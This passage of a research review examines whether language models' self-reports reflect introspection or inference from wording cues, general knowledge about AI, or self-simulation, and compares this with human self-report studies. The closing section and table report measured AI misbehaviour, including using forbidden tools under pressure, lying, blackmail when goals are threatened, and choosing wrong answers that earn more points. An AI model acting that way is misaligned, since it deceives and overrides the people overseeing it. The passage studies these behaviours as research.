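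Blandfort and Pawar propose showing a model all the questions at once and asking for the overall rate, then asking about each question separately and averaging the predictions. If the difficulty is in pooling across questions, the averaged predictions should be more accurate. They also propose making the model write out its answer to each question before predicting. An improvement would mean that the model can simulate its own behaviour but doesn't do so unprompted.

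### Could it explain reports of weights?

The preference weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments are even harder to explain by self-simulation. The model reports five numbers, but if it internally simulated its choice between the two options shown in the report prompt, it could only get "A" or "B".

Even reading its exact confidence in the choice would not be enough. Under the regression model that recovers the weights, that confidence fixes one sum:

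ln(P(A) / P(B)) = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅

The model would have one equation with five unknown weights. In the invented example of Jason Bourne and the vacuum cleaners, the weighted differences added up to +56. A Bourne with a weight of −60 on suction power, +57.5 on dirt capacity and 0 on everything else would reach the same total. To tell the two Bournes apart, the model would need to simulate other choices, at least five in all.

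The model might do this by imagining pairs that differ in only one attribute, such as two machines identical except for noise. It writes the five numbers one after another, so it has several passes in which to do so. Nobody has shown that models do this, and related evidence is discouraging. Lindsey describes an experiment by Laine and colleagues in which models predicted their own outputs fairly well but did barely better than chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would follow.

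The model might instead read the weights, or the weighted differences, partway through the computation that produces the choice. That would explain the five numbers, but it would not be self-simulation in the sense of forming an answer and describing it. The model would be reporting part of how it decides, which is much closer to what people hope introspection provides.

A simple experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. The researcher asks the model for the same character's weights several times, showing a different pair of options each time. If the model works backwards from a simulated choice, its reported weights should shift towards values that favour the option it would choose from that pair. If it reads the weights directly, or has stored a description of them, the reported weights should stay much the same.

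### Changing the intermediate answer

A more direct test would intervene on the simulated answer. In the mountain example, researchers would look for the hidden state that represents "Fuji" while the model works out its report, and replace it with the one for "Everest". A model that simulates should then report "v" instead of "u". Deleting "Fuji" would be less informative, because the damage might spoil the report for other reasons, whereas a swap should produce a particular wrong answer if the model is simulating. The researchers would also have to make the swap before the model extracts the letter, and check that the same swap changes the continuation when the model completes the sentence normally.

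Atkinson and colleagues take a different approach for preference weights. Their fine-tuning adds small adapters to the network. They gradually switch on all the adapters, estimate how much each part contributes to the model's choices and to its self-reports, and measure how similar the two patterns are. Self-simulation requires some overlap, since the model has to make the choice to report on it. But a model that read its weights directly from the parts of the network that make the choice would also show overlap, so similarity alone can't establish self-simulation. To test for it, researchers would have to change the model's internal choice from "A" to "B" during the report and see whether the five numbers change too.

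## Inferring the answer from the wording of the question

A model may describe its behaviour correctly because the question contains wording cues, meaning any text that lets a reader guess the right report. Report training may teach a model to use these cues better, which can produce transfer because questions about new behaviours also contain them.

### Five kinds of cue

Some questions are about an attribute that nearly everyone wants more of, such as "How heavily do you weigh safety when you choose a child's car seat, from −100 to 100?" Anyone would guess a high number and usually be right. An experimenter can fix the question by first training the model to use a weight that nobody would guess, or by asking about an attribute on which tastes differ, such as whether the seat is red.

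Even when the wording is neutral, a model can guess the answer if the base rate is uneven. A model that spells most common words correctly will usually be right if it always answers "yes" to "Will you spell this word correctly?" The test should contain equal numbers of words that the model spells correctly and words that it misspells.

A leading question suggests its own answer. The wording of "As an honest assistant, do you tell users when their business plan is bad?" encourages even a model that flatters everyone to say yes. It would be better to drop the opening phrase and ask for a number: "Out of 20 users with a bad business plan, how many would you tell?"

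A model may also just tend to say yes, and so agree that it writes longer answers to polite users whether or not it does. The experimenter should also ask whether it writes shorter answers to polite users, and count the report as correct only if the model affirms the true description and denies the false one.

Sometimes the evidence for the answer is in text the model can see. If a user asks "Do you apologise too much?" straight after a reply with four apologies, the model can count them, as any other reader could. The experimenter can remove this evidence by asking in a new conversation, or control for it by showing the same reply to another reader and crediting the model only for accuracy beyond that reader's.

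### Guessing the temperature from a sentence

The case that Comșa and Shanahan accept as introspection depends on visible text of this sort. It concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. If the model has given word i a score zᵢ, the probability of picking it at temperature T is

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

If one word is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is sixteen times as likely at 0.5 and only twice as likely at 2. High temperatures therefore produce odder text.

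When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then had it write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered "high". The temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer, so the case meets their definition of introspection. They did not measure how often the model was right, but they note that it was sometimes wrong.

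Song and colleagues measured this in two GPT and two Gemini models. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low temperature after a factual one. They inferred the temperature from the sentence's style, which the request had determined.

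In a second experiment, Song and colleagues showed all four models the sentences, along with the type of sentence requested, and asked for the writer's temperature. A model that had just written a sentence was no more accurate than a different model that read it, as one would expect if the writer had only the text to go on. However, all the models performed at chance level, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider can work out the temperature either.

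The model that wrote the sentence could in principle judge the temperature better than another reader could. It computed a probability for every word it might have chosen, so a run of words to which it gave low probabilities would suggest a high temperature, even if the sentence looks ordinary to another reader. Either the models did not use this information or one sentence contained too little of it.

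### Labels made from a model's own activations

A model's prompt doesn't show its hidden states, so questions about them might seem safe from wording cues. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked models such questions in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, using short first-person statements about conduct. For example, "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" is acceptable, but the same sentence with "hated" is not.

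For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens. This gave a single list of numbers h, which they combined with a fixed list of weights w, called an axis:

a = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A sentence got the label 1 if its value of a was above the median, and 0 otherwise. The model read a series of labelled sentences, and the prompt described the labels as scores for the activation of the model's "brain". The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence.

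Li and colleagues used logistic regression to find a morality axis, the direction that best separated acceptable from unacceptable conduct. They took other axes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better as it read more examples. It did best on the morality axis, and better on the major components than on the minor ones. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

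A person who read the examples in the prompt would soon notice that the 1s go with kind acts and the 0s with cruel ones, or the reverse, and could label the next sentence without knowing anything about the model. Li and colleagues do not claim that the task reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from such examples.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the axis. They shuffled the morality labels among the sentences at random before fitting the logistic regression, so the new axis had no systematic connection with morality. It is still a definite direction in the hidden states, and every new sentence still has a definite position along it. A model that could read its position along any axis should still be able to predict the labels, while a model that relied on the meaning of the sentences would lose its cue. Accuracy fell to near the score for always naming the more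 common label. (This shuffling changes what the model has to predict, unlike shuffling the correct reports during report training.)

The drop is less decisive than it looks, because a model might be able to monitor the parts of its activity that matter for its tasks but not an arbitrary direction. A few hundred examples are also too few to single out one axis in a space with thousands of dimensions, so even a model with full access might be unable to tell which axis the labels referred to. To address the shortage of examples, Singh and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Qwen2.5 that accepts much longer prompts, and they got the same result.

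Their other control leaves the axis unchanged. Before its first layer, a network replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. These layer-0 embeddings contain no information about how the model later processes the sentence. Singh and colleagues averaged them over each sentence and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the labels that came from the later layers. This probe is an input-only baseline, meaning a predictor that receives only the question text.

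Given the same number of examples, the probes matched or beat the models' own predictions for the first principal component. Results for other components were similar. A reader with no access to the hidden states could therefore have done as well as the model just by knowing which words a sentence contains.

### Predicting a conflict from two names

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that look harder to guess. Its prompts contradict something the model knows. A prompt might include the false statement that the capital of France is New York, attributed to Encyclopaedia Britannica or an anonymous Reddit post, followed by a question about the capital of France.

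While the model reasons its way to an answer, the researchers measure how strongly "Paris" and "New York" are present in its hidden states. They copy a hidden state into a separate prompt, replacing the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. The state scores 1 for "Paris" if the continuation mentions Paris, and 0 otherwise. The average score over layers and positions is the belief dominance of "Paris". They sort these averages into low, middle and high.

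In the self-report task, the model reads 30 such questions with their labels, then predicts the labels of other questions without answering them. Llama and Gemma were right more than a third of the time. A third would be the chance level if the labels were equally common.

Singh and colleagues trained probes on the layer-0 embeddings of only two names each. One probe received the subject of the question and the false answer ("France" and "New York"), and another received the true and false answers ("Paris" and "New York"). The probes did not receive the claim, its source or the rest of the question, so nothing in their input indicated a conflict. If the probes still predict the labels, the names must carry the information. The table gives their accuracies in predicting the dominance of the true and the false answer.

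| Predictor | Llama, true | Llama, false | Gemma, true | Gemma, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model itself | .46 | .54 | .48 | .42 |
| Probe on subject and false answer | .50 | .55 | .57 | .50 |
| Probe on true and false answers | .49 | .57 | .55 | .48 |
| Model itself, balanced test | .47 | .39 | .45 | .41 |
| Probe on subject and false answer, balanced test | .49 | .51 | .53 | .50 |
| Probe on true and false answers, balanced test | .50 | .54 | .52 | .48 |

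The probes match or beat the models throughout. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detect something as simple as how common a name is, since models' answers are harder to change when they concern things that appear often in the training data.

The balanced tests contain equal numbers of each label, which matters because the original labels were uneven. For the same reason, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also report macro-F1, a score that weights the three labels equally and gives little credit for naming only one of them. The models scored between .40 and .46, while always naming the most common label would have scored between .17 and .24. A score of .24 means that the most common label covers about 56% of the questions, so in at least one of the sets, always naming it would have given a higher accuracy than any in the first row. On the balanced test, Llama's accuracy falls from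 .54 to .39.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues respond in several ways to the suspicion that the models rely on cues. When the examples and the test questions used different kinds of claim, such as a bare assertion in one and a Reddit post in the other, accuracy was .45, compared with .47 when the kinds matched. So the models did not depend much on how the prompt presented the claim. But the prompts still contained the names, and the models could use a cue such as how famous a city is with any kind of claim.

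They also looked at 356 of 1,000 cases in which the measurements for Llama and Gemma diverged. Each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. This is harder to explain by names alone, although one model may know a name better than the other. Testing a names-only probe on the same 356 cases could show how much of the advantage it reproduces.

In their last experiment, the researchers kept the question the same and added a hidden state for the false answer to Gemma's activity. Gemma then predicted high dominance for the false answer 47% of the time, up from 17%. A hidden state for an unrelated name had much less effect. Since the text didn't change, the predictions depend on what happens inside the model. Singh and colleagues reply that a model that works out its prediction from the names must represent those names internally, so adding the hidden state would disturb this calculation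 too. This would be a little like changing the name in the question. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues grant that ordinary processing could explain the shift.

### Whether the model used the cue

An input-only baseline that matches the model's accuracy shows that the model could have used a shortcut, but not that it did. If someone says at one o'clock that they are hungry, you could have predicted this from the time alone, but they may still have felt hungry. Singh and colleagues accept this limit. They conclude that the published results do not require privileged access, and leave open whether a better version of these tasks could show it.

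In the belief-conflict comparison, the probes learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, so the probes may have found regularities that the models had too few examples to find. This difference matters for whether the models got the answer from the names, but not for whether the names contain it.

Researchers could learn more by comparing the two predictors question by question. Suppose a model and a probe are each right on 55 of 100 questions. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 30. If they are both right on 50, and give the same wrong answers when both are wrong, they probably use the same cue, although some of the overlap may arise because some questions are easier by any method.

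A regression can show whether the model's report adds anything to the baseline:

ln(P(high) / P(not high)) = c₀ + c₁ × baseline's prediction + c₂ × model's report

If c₂ is clearly above zero, the report contains information that the baseline's prediction lacks. The most useful questions are those where the cue points to the wrong answer, as in the earlier example of a Jason Bourne who dislikes strong suction in a vacuum cleaner. A model that gets these right is not relying on that cue.

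### How far the repairs go

The result of an input-only test depends on how much information the baseline can extract from the wording of the question. A linear probe on averaged embeddings ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". If the probe fails, the wording may still contain cues that a better baseline would detect, and these could make c₂ positive in the regression above. Another language model would be a stronger baseline, but if it behaves like the model being tested, it might guess correctly by predicting its own behaviour.

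Comparing a model's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer is a much weaker test. It detects a model that always answers "yes", but not one that answers "yes" to questions about safety and "no" to questions about rudeness.

Paraphrasing a question tests whether a model's self-report depends on the exact wording, but it doesn't remove cues in the question's meaning. If the question is about hotel rooms, a model can guess "quiet" under any phrasing, because most people prefer quiet rooms. Reversing the question detects a tendency to say yes, but a model that guesses from common sense will pass, since it will say that it prefers quiet rooms and deny that it prefers noisy ones.

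Asking a question about a model's internal state can also change that state, however neutral the wording. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models hold conversations and rate states such as their happiness from 0 to 9. They used probes to measure the corresponding internal state before and after the question. Compared with an ordinary next message, the question typically shifted the measured state by about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the state just as much. The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question and more closely to the state after it.

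A question about a passing state may itself create the state that the model then accurately reports. This is less of a problem for dispositions, because researchers can measure the behaviour in separate conversations where nobody asks for a report.

If the question is whether something has changed inside a model, experimenters can add sham trials, in which they ask the same question but change nothing. Let H be the share of real changes that the model reports and F the share of sham trials on which it reports a change. Psychologists measure how well someone tells the two apart with

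d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that reports a change on 90% of trials, whether or not a change occurred, gets a d′ of 0. If it reports a change on 90% of trials with a real change and 10% of trials without one, its d′ is about 2.6.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found that none could tell real changes from sham trials better than chance. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower after a real change. A tendency to give one answer can therefore hide information a model has about a change, as well as make a model seem to have information it lacks.

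Ferrara also compares the model's reports with those of a text-only observer, a copy of the model that receives only the visible output, because a change may be apparent from what the model writes. He acknowledges that the observer scores he reports come from the weakest version of this control. Sham trials also can't show whether a model detects the change itself or only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues test this separately by suggesting a concept through the prompt.

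Another way to deal with visible evidence is to keep the text the same. In Li and colleagues' work, models also had to steer their own activations, which they could do by writing a kinder or crueller sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* repeats the idea with one fixed sentence, which the model has to output on every turn while trying to raise a score. The model isn't told that the score comes from a probe of its hidden states, such as one for positive sentiment. In some sessions the researchers reversed the score, and in others they drew it at random.

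For sentiment, measured positivity rose over the turns under all three kinds of score, so the rise alone was not evidence of control. Some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. Without the random scores, the experimenters might have mistaken a general drift for control.

Choosing preference weights at random is the strongest protection against wording cues, and Plunkett and colleagues' base models could not guess the random weights. Report training also could not have taught a model, for example, that "quiet" usually goes with a high number, because the correct numbers in that training had no connection with the attributes' names.

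Experimenters can't randomise native weights, however, because they need to study them unchanged. Report training may lead a model to spread its common-sense guesses about these weights over the whole scale instead of bunching the guesses near the top. That could raise the correlation between reported and native weights without the model gaining any new information about itself. To test this, researchers could have people and untrained models guess the native weights from the same prompts, then check whether the trained model's reports still predict the weights after controlling for those guesses.

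## People's self-reports as inference

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) compared people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses. They used the comparison to argue that people explain their own judgements and choices by inferring a plausible cause, as a stranger would, rather than by observing how they reached them, and that these inferences are sometimes correct. If this is true of people, a language model could also give a correct self-report without introspecting.

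### Stockings and detergents

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers, to avoid looking foolish, may have denied that the stockings' position influenced their choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics who cite the stockings study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper might, for instance, correctly report that the right-hand pair seemed softer without knowing why.

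In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues raised the average frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

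Some of these explanations may have been correct. If 10% of students give an answer without the cue and 20% give it with the cue, about half of the cued students who gave it would have given it without the cue.

When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. For each cue, they divided the number of students who claimed an influence by an estimate of the number it had really influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%, so for one cue more than twice as many students claimed an influence as had probably been influenced.

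### What the observers guessed

To find out where people's explanations come from, Nisbett and Wilson described the word-pair study to people who hadn't taken part and asked how likely each cue was to affect the answers. These observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' claims about themselves. Both the guesses and the claims correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects.

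Another study used an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage did not detectably change the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shorter version predicted almost the same effect, although they had no reaction to the passage to remember.

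Nisbett and Wilson adopted the psychologist Daryl Bem's 1967 argument that if people's reports about themselves don't differ from observers' reports, there is no need to assume that the self-reports draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge".

Their most detailed test was an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee during her interview, had been in a car accident, and was someone the participant expected to meet. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who didn't see the file, answered questions such as how much more they would like someone if they knew the person was attractive.

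The researchers measured each fact's true effect by comparing the average ratings with and without it. The table shows how closely the participants' average reports matched these effects and the observers' average predictions.

| Quality rated | Correlation with true effects | Correlation with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
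| Likeability | −.31 | .89 |

The observers' predictions about intelligence correlated .98 with the true effects, but on the other qualities they did about as badly as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson attribute both results to shared beliefs about causes. Most people in a culture agree on what makes someone seem intelligent, and these beliefs are roughly right. Few people would guess that expecting to meet someone makes them rate that person more favourably.

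The tie on intelligence is weak evidence against introspection. Both groups were almost perfect, so the participants might have introspected, relied on common beliefs or done both.

The tie on likeability is more informative because the participants made nearly the same mistakes as the observers. If the participants had been able to observe what influenced them, they should have avoided some of these mistakes.

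Nisbett and Wilson propose counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than reports from observers given a general description of the situation. This is a reasonable standard of proof, but a person who fails to meet it may still have access to the cause of their behaviour.

Averaging could also hide self-knowledge. Each participant read only one file, so the researchers could estimate a fact's average effect but not its effect on a particular person. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and each participant correctly reported the effect on themselves. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so an observer who predicted no effect would seem as accurate as the participants.

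Each correlation in the table is also based on only five facts. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval around −.31 runs from about −.94 to .79.

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and his colleagues had used the wrong statistical tests in several studies. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and recommended studying the conditions under which people have such access.

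Nisbett and Wilson make a narrower claim than people often attribute to them. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They say their studies don't rule out accurate reports of these processes, for example if someone interrupted people in the middle of a judgement or coached them to pay attention to it.

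Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know many private facts about themselves, including their sensations, intentions and personal history. A person who knows that they have always hated being slapped on the back can explain their reaction to a stranger better than an observer can. They would attribute this advantage to the person's private knowledge, not to access to the process that produced the reaction.

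### Bem, Carruthers and the swapped photographs

According to Bem's self-perception theory, people learn their own attitudes partly the way an observer would, from their behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. Someone who writes an essay against their own opinion, and believes they chose freely to write it, may conclude that they agree with some of it. If someone forced them to write it, that explains the essay, and they have less reason to revise their opinion.

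People do typically change their opinions more in the first situation. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell asked participants who had written such an essay what their opinion had been a week earlier. Those whose opinions had changed said that they had always held their current opinion. This shows that they didn't notice the change, but it doesn't show that they inferred their new opinion from the essay.

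In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%), and no more than 26% when including swaps they mentioned later. Johansson and colleagues call this failure choice blindness.

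Participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as those they had. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which couldn't have been the reason for their original choice. Other explanations fitted only the face they had chosen, so that choice still had some influence on what people said.

In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the opposite mistake in participants, who confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action. The participants seem to have taken their own movement as evidence of what they had chosen.

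The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a general theory of self-knowledge that would explain such errors. He argues that people use the same mental faculty to interpret themselves and others. In their own case, this faculty can use sensory experiences, including mental images and inner speech, but it has no direct access to judgements or decisions. People have to infer these, usually without noticing.

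On Carruthers's view, people usually know themselves better than observers do because they have more evidence. An experiment in which people outperform observers would therefore not refute his theory. It would show that people have information the observers lack, but not whether they know themselves by introspection or by interpreting that information.

### When people can remember how they did it

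Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, agree that people often infer their reasons, but think psychologists can predict when. In their account, people can report information that they attended to and either still hold in short-term memory or can retrieve from long-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head may first work out that 7 times 45 is 315, and can report that step before giving the answer, 765. If they add 3 and 4, they remember the answer and have no steps to report. Practice can also make steps automatic, so that people can no longer report them.

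Ericsson and Simon use this account to reinterpret a 1931 experiment by Maier that Nisbett and Wilson had cited. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When participants were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint when he questioned them.

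Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even these participants noticed the hint's influence, because some others received a useless hint before the helpful one and all of them credited the useless one. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the moving cord. Those who didn't mention it said the solution had come in a single step. They may have recognised the solution so quickly that they had no intermediate thought to report.

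The wording of an experimenter's question also matters. A person who answers "yes" when asked whether they used a particular subgoal may be guessing, but if they describe the right subgoal unprompted, they are more likely to be remembering it. Ericsson and Simon warn that a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourages people to theorise about themselves. A question about how heavily someone weighs price across many choices is also general, though Ericsson and Simon allow that a person who consciously used the same rule each time could report it.

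### Attribute weights in people

In several experiments before 1977, researchers asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how heavily they weighed different facts when diagnosing patients or assessing shares. The researchers then compared the answers with weights they estimated from the experts' decisions. A review by Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies, but Nisbett and Wilson point out that almost all the studies also found some agreement.

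They attribute this agreement to training. A clinician learns which test scores indicate schizophrenia and can repeat those rules without observing their own judgement. Nisbett and Wilson propose asking experts for their weights before they see any cases, asking what weights they learned to use, or asking what weights a colleague would use. A self-report would be evidence of awareness only if it predicted the expert's real weights better than these answers did. (Asking a model about AI systems in general instead of about "you" follows the same reasoning.)

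In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, with nine attributes for each option. They then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices, allowing for shortcuts such as considering only one attribute.

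For each participant, Morris and colleagues correlated the reported and estimated weights across the nine attributes. The average correlation was .80 in one study of homes, .86 in another and .57 for films. They also asked 147 decision researchers to predict the result for homes, and the average prediction was .44.

Many participants had an easy task, because about half of those choosing homes used only one attribute. Without them, the averages were still .75 and .82. Participants could also often say which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, when about 17% would have done so by chance.

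The researchers then paired each participant from one study of homes and the study of films with an observer who saw all 100 choices. The observers, unlike the participants, earned more money for more accurate answers. Their correlations averaged about .63 for homes and .32 for films, well below the participants' .80 and .57.

These observers had much better evidence than those in the job-applicant experiment, who had only a short description. Morris and colleagues also scored each person separately, so individual differences couldn't cancel out. Their results are therefore better evidence that people know something about their own choices that others can't easily infer. The observers' .63 shows that someone can learn a lot about a person's preferences by studying what they choose. People who infer their own preferences this way can know them without introspecting.

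Morris and colleagues think the participants probably introspected, but acknowledge other explanations. Participants might have remembered earlier choices between real homes, or relied on beliefs such as "I'm the kind of person who would really hate a small home". If such beliefs explained participants' advantage over observers, one might expect observers from similar backgrounds to guess more accurately, but demographic similarity made almost no difference. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate either. These results make the other explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

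Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, reports a much less encouraging result. Only 12.9% of 471 participants correctly identified which of nine attributes had mattered most to them, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. But each participant made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues' simulations of their own task showed that measuring individual weights accurately required many choices. Farber's participants may therefore have known their preferences better than the result suggests.

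The human figure of about .80 that Plunkett and colleagues compare with their models' .74 and .75 probably comes from the results for homes. Adam Morris worked on both papers. The comparison is rough, because the human figure averages separate correlations for each person, many of whom considered only one attribute, while the models' figures pool the weights of all their characters. Human accuracy also depends a lot on the kind of choice, since Morris and colleagues' figure for films was .57.

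### Where models differ from people

Participants in Morris and colleagues' study could remember some of their choices when they reported their weights. They had to look at each pair of options for at least seven seconds before choosing, and they were told to pay attention to how they chose. Someone who remembered repeatedly choosing the larger home could infer that size mattered to them.

The models that Plunkett and colleagues tested couldn't see their earlier choices when they made their reports, because they chose and reported in separate conversations. Bem's theory in its usual form therefore can't explain the reports, although the fine-tuning might have stored a description of the choices in the models.

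Ericsson and Simon's account doesn't apply directly to models either, because a model starting a new conversation has no short-term memory of earlier choices to report. It is like a person who has forgotten all their choices but kept the tastes behind them. Such a person might still know their tastes, but not by remembering how they chose.

Models also differ from people in what experimenters can change. Morris and colleagues suggest influencing people's choices in a way that is hard to predict, for example with subtle visual cues, and checking whether their reports change accordingly. Fine-tuning a model to choose according to random weights is a similar intervention on a much larger scale, and the model can't infer those weights from shared beliefs like those behind the job-applicant ratings.

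Experimenters can also ask a model the same question repeatedly without it remembering its previous answers. Plunkett and colleagues averaged up to ten reports per character, each from a separate conversation. A person who answered the same question ten times might try to stay consistent, so their answers could agree closely even if the first was a guess.

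## Answering from general knowledge of language models

The observers in Nisbett and Wilson's studies could predict what participants would report because both groups shared a culture's beliefs about people. A language model similarly learns beliefs about language models from its training text. An answer such as "I would probably give in when the user insists" may be right only because most AI assistants would give in.

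Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered a large body of training text with a list of AI-related terms, which flagged 9.30% of it. That figure probably overstates the share that is about AI, since such lists also catch irrelevant pages. The text about AI ranges from science fiction to research papers on models that cheat at their tasks.

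This text affects what models do as well as what they know. Tice and colleagues trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, then had each choose between a safe and an unsafe action as an AI assistant. The model trained on the full text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the other. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, lowered the rate to 9%. A model's behaviour and its self-reports could therefore agree because both come from the same training text.

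Models seem to learn to apply such descriptions to themselves later in training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) tested small models at different stages of training with questions about consciousness. Before its training as an assistant, a version of the open model OLMo 2 referred to AI systems in the third person in 29% of its continuations. It rarely wrote as an AI itself, and when it did, it was usually continuing a story about a chatbot. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in text similar to OLMo 2's initial training data, and more than 2,000 times per billion in the example dialogues later used to train it as an assistant. Šekrst did not study reports about tendencies such as sycophancy, but a model could learn to make these in the same way, by restating in the first person what it has already learned about AI assistants.

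If this account is correct, a model should describe AI agents in general as accurately as it describes itself, and its self-reports should fit other models' behaviour as closely as its own. Blandfort and Pawar tested both predictions.

### Taking "you" out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar compared twelve set-ups. Six were small or mid-size models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with reasoning switched off and with brief reasoning. They measured each of the nine kinds of behaviour under a range of conditions, such as sycophancy in each of 23 exam subjects. They then scored each prediction method by how well its predictions correlated with the measured rates across conditions. A method that gave the same prediction for every condition scored zero.

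They tried fifteen methods. In the simplest, the model read a description of the situation and answered a question such as "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?" The generic-subject question was the same but about capable AI agents in general. Other methods showed the model its own past rates or the exact test questions, or left the model out and averaged the measured behaviour of the other models.

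With so many methods, some would do well by luck, so Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording of each prompt using one set of conditions, wrote down thirteen predictions, and then scored the remaining conditions only once. Nine predictions were correct, one was partly correct, and three were wrong.

When the models saw only a description and not the exact test questions, their answers about AI agents in general correlated .16 with their own behaviour, compared with .04 for their answers about themselves. The table gives the correlations when the models could see the questions. Its last two columns show how well a model's behaviour can be predicted from the other models' answers about themselves and from the other models' measured behaviour.

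| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating applicants differently by age, gender or race | .26 | .26 | .29 | .31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | .06 | .43 | .28 | .46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | .43 | .40 | .62 | .83 |
| Abandoning a right answer when a user objects | .37 | .43 | .43 | .67 |
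| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | .29 | .38 | .53 | .89 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | .11 | −.09 | .24 | −.09 |
| Passing the customer to a human agent | .22 | .02 | .21 | .38 |
| Lying under pressure | .20 | .37 | .17 | .73 |
| Blackmail and similar acts when its goals are threatened | .18 | .27 | .32 | .30 |
| Average over all models and behaviours | .24 | .28 | .35 | .53 |

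Asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself. The generic question did better by about .03 (95% interval −.03 to +.10), a difference that could easily be chance.

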